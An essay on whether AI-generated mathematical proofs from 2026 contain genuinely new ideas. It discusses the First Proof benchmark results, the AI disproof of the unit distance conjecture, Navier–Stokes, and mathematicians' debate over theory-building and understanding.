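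Even if OpenAI's model produced every strategy, a person who judged which one to pursue contributed to the research. Recognising a promising approach is a large part of research, so this help matters more for a claim about creativity than correcting a calculation would. Google DeepMind's team didn't intervene while Aletheia was working, though it used its own expertise to choose between the two versions' answers.

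### The second batch

The organisers tightened the procedure for the next round. Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact* reports that some first-batch solutions were nearly impossible to check, and that the team turned down offers to test companies' internal models. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the new test, which four of the original eleven authors ran. Hairer was not among them and did not supply a problem, so one shouldn't attribute the paper's conclusions to him.

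This time the organisers ran every system themselves, with a limit of 24 hours and no human help. The ten problems had known proofs of at most eight pages. Thirty specialists graded the answers without knowing which system had written them, and at least two read each answer. An answer passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

One of the four systems was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which received a single prompt per problem. The others were harnesses, programs that call an AI model many times and have it check and revise its work. ProofCouncil came from a team based mainly at ETH Zurich, the Moonshot Harness from UCLA and Momus from Princeton. The editors' decisions on the individual answers add up as follows:

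| System | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Passes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | $117 |
| Princeton Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 1 | $1,014 |

Seven of the ten problems received a passing answer from at least one system. ProofCouncil has only nine grades because errors in OpenAI's service prevented it from answering problem 6. The organisers thought it would plausibly have solved that problem, since ChatGPT 5.5 Pro did. This probably explains why Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gives the best system's score as "six or seven". Technical faults also corrupted some of Momus's runs, so its score may understate its ability.

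The referees noticed the same weakness Hairer had complained about in February. The AI answers often explained routine steps in great detail and passed quickly over the hardest ones. On problem 4, in metric geometry, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, but the paper it named contained no such theorem.

### How original were the answers?

Problem 5 was closest to Hairer's own field. Oleg Butkovsky, Jonathan Mattingly and Lorenzo Zambotti set it, and it concerns the equation

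∂ₜu = ½∂ₓ²u + δ₀(u) + ξ

on an interval, with u equal to zero at both ends. The term δ₀(u) is an infinitely concentrated push that acts only where u is zero, and ξ is white noise. The problem was to decide whether the equation can have more than one invariant measure, that is, more than one long-run statistical equilibrium. It can't, but the usual methods of proof require a less singular push. The three mathematicians had needed four to five weeks and a combination of different expertise.

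ProofCouncil solved it differently. It used the stochastic sewing lemma, a tool from Khoa Lê for adding up many small random contributions, to show that the push has only a limited effect. It then compared the equation with the simpler one that has no push, and showed that any event with probability zero in the simpler equation's equilibrium also has probability zero for the solution at any fixed positive time. Uniqueness follows. The intermediate result is somewhat stronger than the one in the human proof, which used the sewing lemma in another way. All three referees rated the answer essentially flawless, while the other three systems failed.

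This is good evidence against the view that AI can only reproduce known arguments. Whether it counts against Hairer's February statement depends on what he meant by a "genuinely new idea or concept". ProofCouncil introduced no new concept, but it used an existing lemma in a new way to get a stronger result, which is an idea in the ordinary sense.

Problem 7 was whether a certain space, built from patterns of crossing curves, can always be shrunk to a point. All four systems correctly found that it can't. But Sucharit Sarkar, who set the problem, had written beforehand that the new idea was the definition of the space, and that he and his colleagues found a counterexample almost as soon as they looked for one. People had created the concept and the AI systems answered a question about it, which is the division of labour Hairer described.

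Problem 3 was about weighted sums of coin flips. Its authors thought their main contribution was a connection with the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, a statement about how many subsets of a list of numbers have a non-negative sum. None of the systems made this connection. ProofCouncil still passed with a partial answer, which included a family of cases that the referees thought was new.

Problem 9 came nearest to requiring a new concept. The systems had to find a combinatorial meaning for certain coefficients, which meant finding a natural collection of objects that the coefficients count. Three systems found correct answers that differed from each other and from the human one. The referees considered ProofCouncil's the best of the three, and simpler but more contrived than the human answer. The systems could therefore construct a suitable definition when someone specified what it had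 to do, but were less good at making it natural.

The organisers wrote in June that they had no concrete proposals for measuring whether AI can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions and frameworks. First Proof can show that AI finds new arguments, but it can't settle whether AI builds theories until someone designs such a test.

### The third batch

Four months later the scores were much higher. First Proof (2026) reported on 14 October that ProofCouncil had solved nine of ten new problems and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seven, and that each problem had been solved by at least one system. The limit on the known proofs had risen to twelve pages, and the cost had fallen to $1,888 for ProofCouncil and $36 for GPT-6 Astra. According to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), ProofCouncil now used newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the improvement doesn't come from the harness alone.

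The organisers also began to deduct points for wrong answers, to encourage systems to report when they had no solution. Anthropic's entry, Siege, left some of the problems unanswered. Humanize, which used Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download, solved none of the ten. First Proof reported that every answer Humanize gave contained major errors.

The AI systems' explanations improved less than the correctness of their proofs. Referees gave a third of ProofCouncil's answers a negative average score for exposition, and found the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers. Hairer had asked what the point of mathematics is if you can't explain it, so a correct proof that specialists find badly explained gives him only part of what he wanted from AI.

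## Whether the AI proofs of 2026 contain new ideas

The people who set the First Proof questions already had short proofs. In 2026 AI systems also solved famous open problems, and those proofs are a better place to look for new ideas.

Mathematicians drew very different conclusions from the AI proofs of 2026. Jacob Tsimerman ended his Fields Medal lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia in July by suggesting that AI would become superhuman at mathematics within a few years. He expected it to propose conjectures and insightful definitions as well as proofs (Freiberger and Thomas, 2026, *ICM 2026*). Yu Deng of the University of Chicago, who won the medal at the same congress, thought mathematicians would keep supplying the new theories and frameworks while AI did "some of the technical details", according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with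 the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. Deng's forecast is close to what Hairer had said in February.

### The unit distance disproof

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid does well if one scales it properly. In a grid with spacing one, two points are √m apart when the horizontal and vertical steps between them, a and b, satisfy a² + b² = m. Some numbers are a sum of two squares in several ways:

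1105 = 4² + 33² = 9² + 32² = 12² + 31² = 23² + 24²

In a large grid, each point far enough from the edge has 32 others at distance √1105, and dividing all lengths by √1105 turns these into unit distances. If the best distance is chosen in place of √1105, a grid of n points has at least n^(1 + c/log log n) unit distances, where c is a positive constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks to zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that the same is true for every arrangement of points, not just grids.

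In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture by constructing arrangements of n points with at least n^(1+ε) unit distances, where ε is a fixed positive number. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, simplify the proof and trace where its parts came from. Their ε is only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but Senger (2026), in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*, notes that one of them, Will Sawin, soon raised the exponent to about 1.014.

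The construction starts by treating grid points as complex numbers a + bi, where a and b are integers. The model replaced these with larger number systems, the rings of integers of number fields. Each number in such a system has f complex coordinates. Let U be the set of numbers, allowing a fixed denominator, whose coordinates all have absolute value one. Adding a member of U to any point moves every coordinate by one unit. So taking all the points within a bounded region and keeping only the first coordinate of each gives a set in the plane with many unit distances.

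If n is the number of points, then n is at most Aᶠ, and twice the number of unit distances is at least Bᶠ, for constants A and B. When B is larger than A, the exponent is at least

log B / log A > 1

and it stays there however large f becomes. That is all the disproof needs.

Making B larger than A requires a big set U. In the simplified proof, a single prime such as 101 splits into f pairs of factors in the larger system, just as 5 splits into (2 + i)(2 − i) among the grid numbers. There are (k + 1)ᶠ ways to distribute k copies of each pair, and a pigeonhole argument turns a large enough share of them into members of U. Versions of this argument were already in the literature. Golod and Shafarevich's infinite towers of number fields, which keep the spacing of the numbers under control as f grows, were also known, and other mathematicians had used such towers for error-correcting codes and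 sphere packings.

The new step was to let f grow. Erdős kept one number system and used more and more primes, whereas the model kept the primes fixed and changed the system. Sawin explains that this was easy to miss because replacing the grid with any other fixed system and letting the region grow gives Erdős's bound again, so nothing suggests that a sequence of systems would do better. Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using systems of bounded size. He had thought of letting the size grow but considered it "a very scary dynamic". The model's recorded reasoning includes the remark that an enormous degree (the size of the system) might be "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples".

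The experts who wrote the companion paper judged the result differently. Arul Shankar of the University of Toronto thought it showed that AI models can have "original ingenious ideas". Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester called the construction a natural, though highly non-trivial, generalisation of Erdős's own, and noted that it introduced no powerful new geometric tools. Melanie Matchett Wood believed that the right group of experts would have found the counterexample in a similar time if they had looked for one. But nobody had assembled such a group, because most experts thought the conjecture was true, so the decision to look for a counterexample was part of the discovery.

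Timothy Gowers, another of the paper's authors, suggested a way to measure how much of an idea a proof requires. Imagine the shortest string of hints, k bits long, that would let an expert reconstruct the proof in time t. The difficulty is then roughly

2ᵏ + t

because an expert without the hints could try all 2ᵏ strings. "Look for a counterexample" costs about one bit, or somewhat more if the advice is surprising. Sawin offered a second hint, to try number fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes small. Gowers guessed that the full list would be short, and much shorter than the one for Guth and Katz's solution of a related Erdős problem, which brought unexpected tools into the subject. He admitted that he was "speculating wildly".

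Measuring originality in bits of hints is useful for thinking about Hairer's claim because it makes originality a matter of degree. Ten more bits make a blind search about a thousand times longer, so an AI system won't get very far on speed alone and also has to guess well. Gowers saw no obvious sign in the model's reasoning that it explored possible hints much less efficiently than people do, and he bet that progress would not level off soon.

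### Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis

The Navier–Stokes equations describe a fluid with velocity u and pressure p:

∂ₜu + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f

where the fluid cannot be compressed, ν is its viscosity and f is an outside force, such as the push of a propeller. One version of the famous problem asks whether a smooth flow under a smooth force can develop a singularity, a point where the speed becomes infinite after a finite time. OpenAI's agents proved in September that it can.

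Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the strategy used in the AI proofs to earlier work by Diego Córdoba and his former doctoral student Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Most people working on the problem simulated a promising flow on a computer and then bounded the errors. Martínez-Zoroa's 2021 thesis introduced methods that needed no computer. He and Córdoba built a flow from infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved solution, so that the combination develops a singularity.

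The difficulty was the force. Each layer needs only a smooth one, but infinitely many smooth functions can add up to a rough one. A simple example is

sin(4x)/2 + sin(16x)/4 + sin(64x)/8 + …

The waves get smaller, but each wave's maximum slope is double that of the one before, and their sum has no slope anywhere. By 2023 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had found a singularity for a version of the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Their version included a rough force, but the prize problem required a smooth one.

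The AI work supplied the missing step, a cascade of layers whose total force stays smooth. About 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes proof, and another model took 17 more hours to translate it into Lean. Twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had announced the corresponding result for the Euler equations, obtained with several AI models. OpenAI acknowledged that rumours about the pair's work had prompted its own attempt. The people involved gave conflicting accounts, and Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents might have had access to the pair's work. That makes it harder to say how much the agents found for themselves.

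This fits Deng's division of labour fairly well. Charles Fefferman of Princeton, who wrote the official statement of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. But "technical details" seems to understate a step that the method's inventors had not managed to take. Perelman also completed a programme that someone else had begun, and few mathematicians would say he had no ideas of his own.

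The idea is even harder to find for the Riemann hypothesis, a 19th-century conjecture about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November Alpöge announced that he had proved it with Anthropic's model Claude. He published a four-page note and a Lean proof of 17 million lines (Pagel 2026, *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*). On Gowers's measure, even a proof that long could need only a short string of hints, but someone would have to digest it to find out.

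### Does a new method count as a new idea?

Erdős problem 1196 is a much smaller result but a good test. It concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. People who had tried the problem had begun by translating it into probability theory. In April, Liam Price, an amateur with no formal training in mathematics, gave it to ChatGPT, which solved it without that translation. Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, reports that Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford compared the approach to a chess opening that people had overlooked because of "human aesthetics and convention". The argument took less than a page, according to Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026).

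Mathematicians would ordinarily call that a new idea, and they would say the same of letting f grow in the unit distance problem. If Hairer's phrase "a genuinely new idea or concept" covers new ways of using existing tools, counterexamples to his February observation had appeared by May. If he meant a new object that others can build on, as they did on regularity structures, the unit distance disproof doesn't supply one. The paper describes two lemmas as its main novelty, and the definitions in both are standard.

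Hairer's co-author Abouzaid had suggested judging mathematics by the questions it raises, and the disproof does reasonably well by that standard. Sawin examined whether the same approach could work for the number of distinct distances, or for unit distances in three dimensions, and found serious obstacles in both cases. Bloom expected many number theorists to look again at open problems in geometry. Senger had left an attack on the upper bound unfinished and unpublished since 2021, and released it because of the new interest.

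A sceptic can reply that AI systems find such things mainly through persistence. Gowers (2026) considers this possibility in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, written in August, days after OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems. One solution gave the first example of a non-sofic group, and he regarded the existence of such groups as one of the most important open questions in group theory. He suggests that LLMs do best where one can try many ideas, not necessarily very novel ones, until one works, and that people are still better, "for the moment", at conceptual arguments that come from digging deeper into a problem. Experts were often amazed by the AI solutions at first, then decided on closer inspection that a suitable person could have found them with one small hint.

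That reaction deserves some suspicion. Tsimerman, who had worked on the unit distance problem himself, warned that people are always tempted to call a finished proof obvious. Hairer's theory can also be reduced to a short hint, which is to expand the solution in terms of the noise instead of polynomials. The hard part was developing that hint into a theory, which included writing definitions that nobody had written down before. A fair comparison depends on how much of that kind of work the AI systems did after their own first steps. In the unit distance case they did relatively little, since existing number theory supplied most of what they needed.

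### Is theory-building a separate ability?

François Charton, an engineer at the AI company AxiomMath, told Physics World in May that theory-building was "completely out of reach right now" for AI. He expected breakthroughs to depend on mathematicians for some time. Bloom said in the same article that, as far as he knew, AI had done nothing interesting in category theory, one of the most abstract parts of mathematics.

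Tsimerman told Understanding AI that people had made this kind of argument before, first saying that AI could talk but would never do mathematics, and then that it could do contest problems but never research. Gowers agrees with him about where AI is heading, guessing in a footnote to the companion paper by Alon and colleagues that it will soon reach a high level at building theories, formulating definitions and asking interesting questions.

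Past failed predictions are a reason to distrust the next one, but not a strong reason to expect AI to develop mathematical theories soon, because definitions are harder to score than proofs. Greg Burnham of the research group Epoch AI thinks the evidence so far is compatible both with a limit on what AI can do in mathematics and with AI producing genuinely novel work.

There is a better argument for Tsimerman's side in Gowers's account of how people solve problems. Suppose one wants to prove that every object with property P also has property Q. Often the way through is to find a third property R:

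P ⇒ R ⇒ Q

The solver has to come up with R, which may have no name, and choosing it amounts to making a small definition. Proofs by induction often work the same way, because the solver has to replace the original statement with a stronger one that is easier to carry from each step to the next. A system that solves hard problems must already do some of this. On this view, a theory comes from doing this many times in pursuit of a difficult goal, and regularity structures seem to be an example.

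However, R only has to work once. A framework is valuable if it is useful in different branches of mathematics and other people use it, so its maker needs some sense of problems that have not yet come up. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto writes in the companion paper that many people in his area, algebraic and arithmetic geometry, work on "programs" rather than "problems". AI had had little effect there by May, though he didn't expect that to last. He also observes that the best autonomous results came from running models through lists of problems, which is almost the opposite of spending years on a few questions.

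Developers can change what they train for. The Stanford Daily's *‘Like space aliens landing’* (2026) describes a programme by the US defence research agency DARPA to build an AI co-author that can propose useful abstractions as well as prove things about them. Developers could, for instance, reward a model for definitions that shorten the proofs of many unrelated theorems. That reward would not capture everything mathematicians want from a definition, but it could be used in training.

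Theory-building therefore looks more like an extension of problem solving than a wholly separate ability, though it also requires harder judgements. But Tsimerman and Gowers are making forecasts, and the unit distance and Navier–Stokes results don't offer other mathematicians a framework comparable to regularity structures.

### Is human understanding part of the aim?

In his public lecture at the Philadelphia congress, Terence Tao assumed that AI would soon do a reasonable share of mathematical tasks and asked what mathematicians should then want. The Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026) lists the stages he described. Someone finds a proof and someone verifies it. People then have to explain it well enough for others to understand, and the community has to value and use the result. A few results eventually enter the standard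 theory in textbooks, where engineers and physicists can find them.

Tao said that AI is good at the first two stages, partly because people spent centuries on the last one, building the definitions and mature theories that AI draws on. Freiberger and Thomas report that he considered the final stage the most valuable and the least open to optimisation by AI. This supports Hairer's emphasis on frameworks, though mathematicians also depend on earlier theory, as Hairer did on rough paths and renormalisation.

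The Fields medallists take a firmer position in their declaration of 11 September. They describe solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding, and warn that mass-producing true-or-false answers "could destroy fertile ground instead of breathing life into new ideas". Deng, Hairer and Tao are among the 25 original signatories, according to a list that theHigherGeometer (2026) posted on Mastodon. A week later the declaration had over 7,000 signatures, according to Proofs and Prompts.

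The declaration is the clearest public sign of Hairer's views since the February interview. Its account of what mathematics is for matches what he had said in Astana. It doesn't show whether he now expects AI to build theories, because someone could accept the declaration's aims and still share Tsimerman's forecast. The mention of "AI4Math" on his homepage doesn't show this either.

Gowers declined to sign, and Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, explains that he agreed with much of it. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem for cubes and began taking differences:

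1, 8, 27, 64, 125 → 7, 19, 37, 61 → 12, 18, 24 → 6, 6

He found that the difference sequences of nth powers always end in a constant row of n!, which did not prove the theorem. But he later understood difference sequences far better than he would have from a lesson, so he accepts that working on a problem teaches people something whether or not they solve it. He still rejects ranking understanding above solving problems. Some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand, while others, including him, seek understanding in order to solve problems, and he doesn't want to tell the second group that their temperament is wrong.

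Gowers is right that the declaration presents one attitude as the correct one. But even mathematicians who mainly want to solve problems have a practical reason to care about understanding. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Cohn (2026) argues that understanding is inseparable from usefulness, because people who lack crucial understanding can't work out what they need to know. They would not know which question to ask the AI.

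Even before AI, William Thurston's early career showed that correct and original proofs can leave a field with fewer people to have the next idea. He proved a string of dramatic theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, but was much less successful at communicating the ideas behind them. In a 1994 essay that Understanding AI discusses, he recalled that other mathematicians left the field and it died out. Tao has a similar worry, and wrote in September that companies are mining good open problems in a "non-renewable fashion" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

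Litt is more hopeful. He imagines a library that contains a proof of every theorem, with guides who can find any answer and explain it. He argues that mathematicians there would be thrilled and would immediately start asking questions and working to understand the answers. Much depends on how well the guides explain the proofs. Thurston's colleagues had the theorems but not enough explanation, and a reader of the 17 million lines of Lean behind the Riemann hypothesis is in much the same position.
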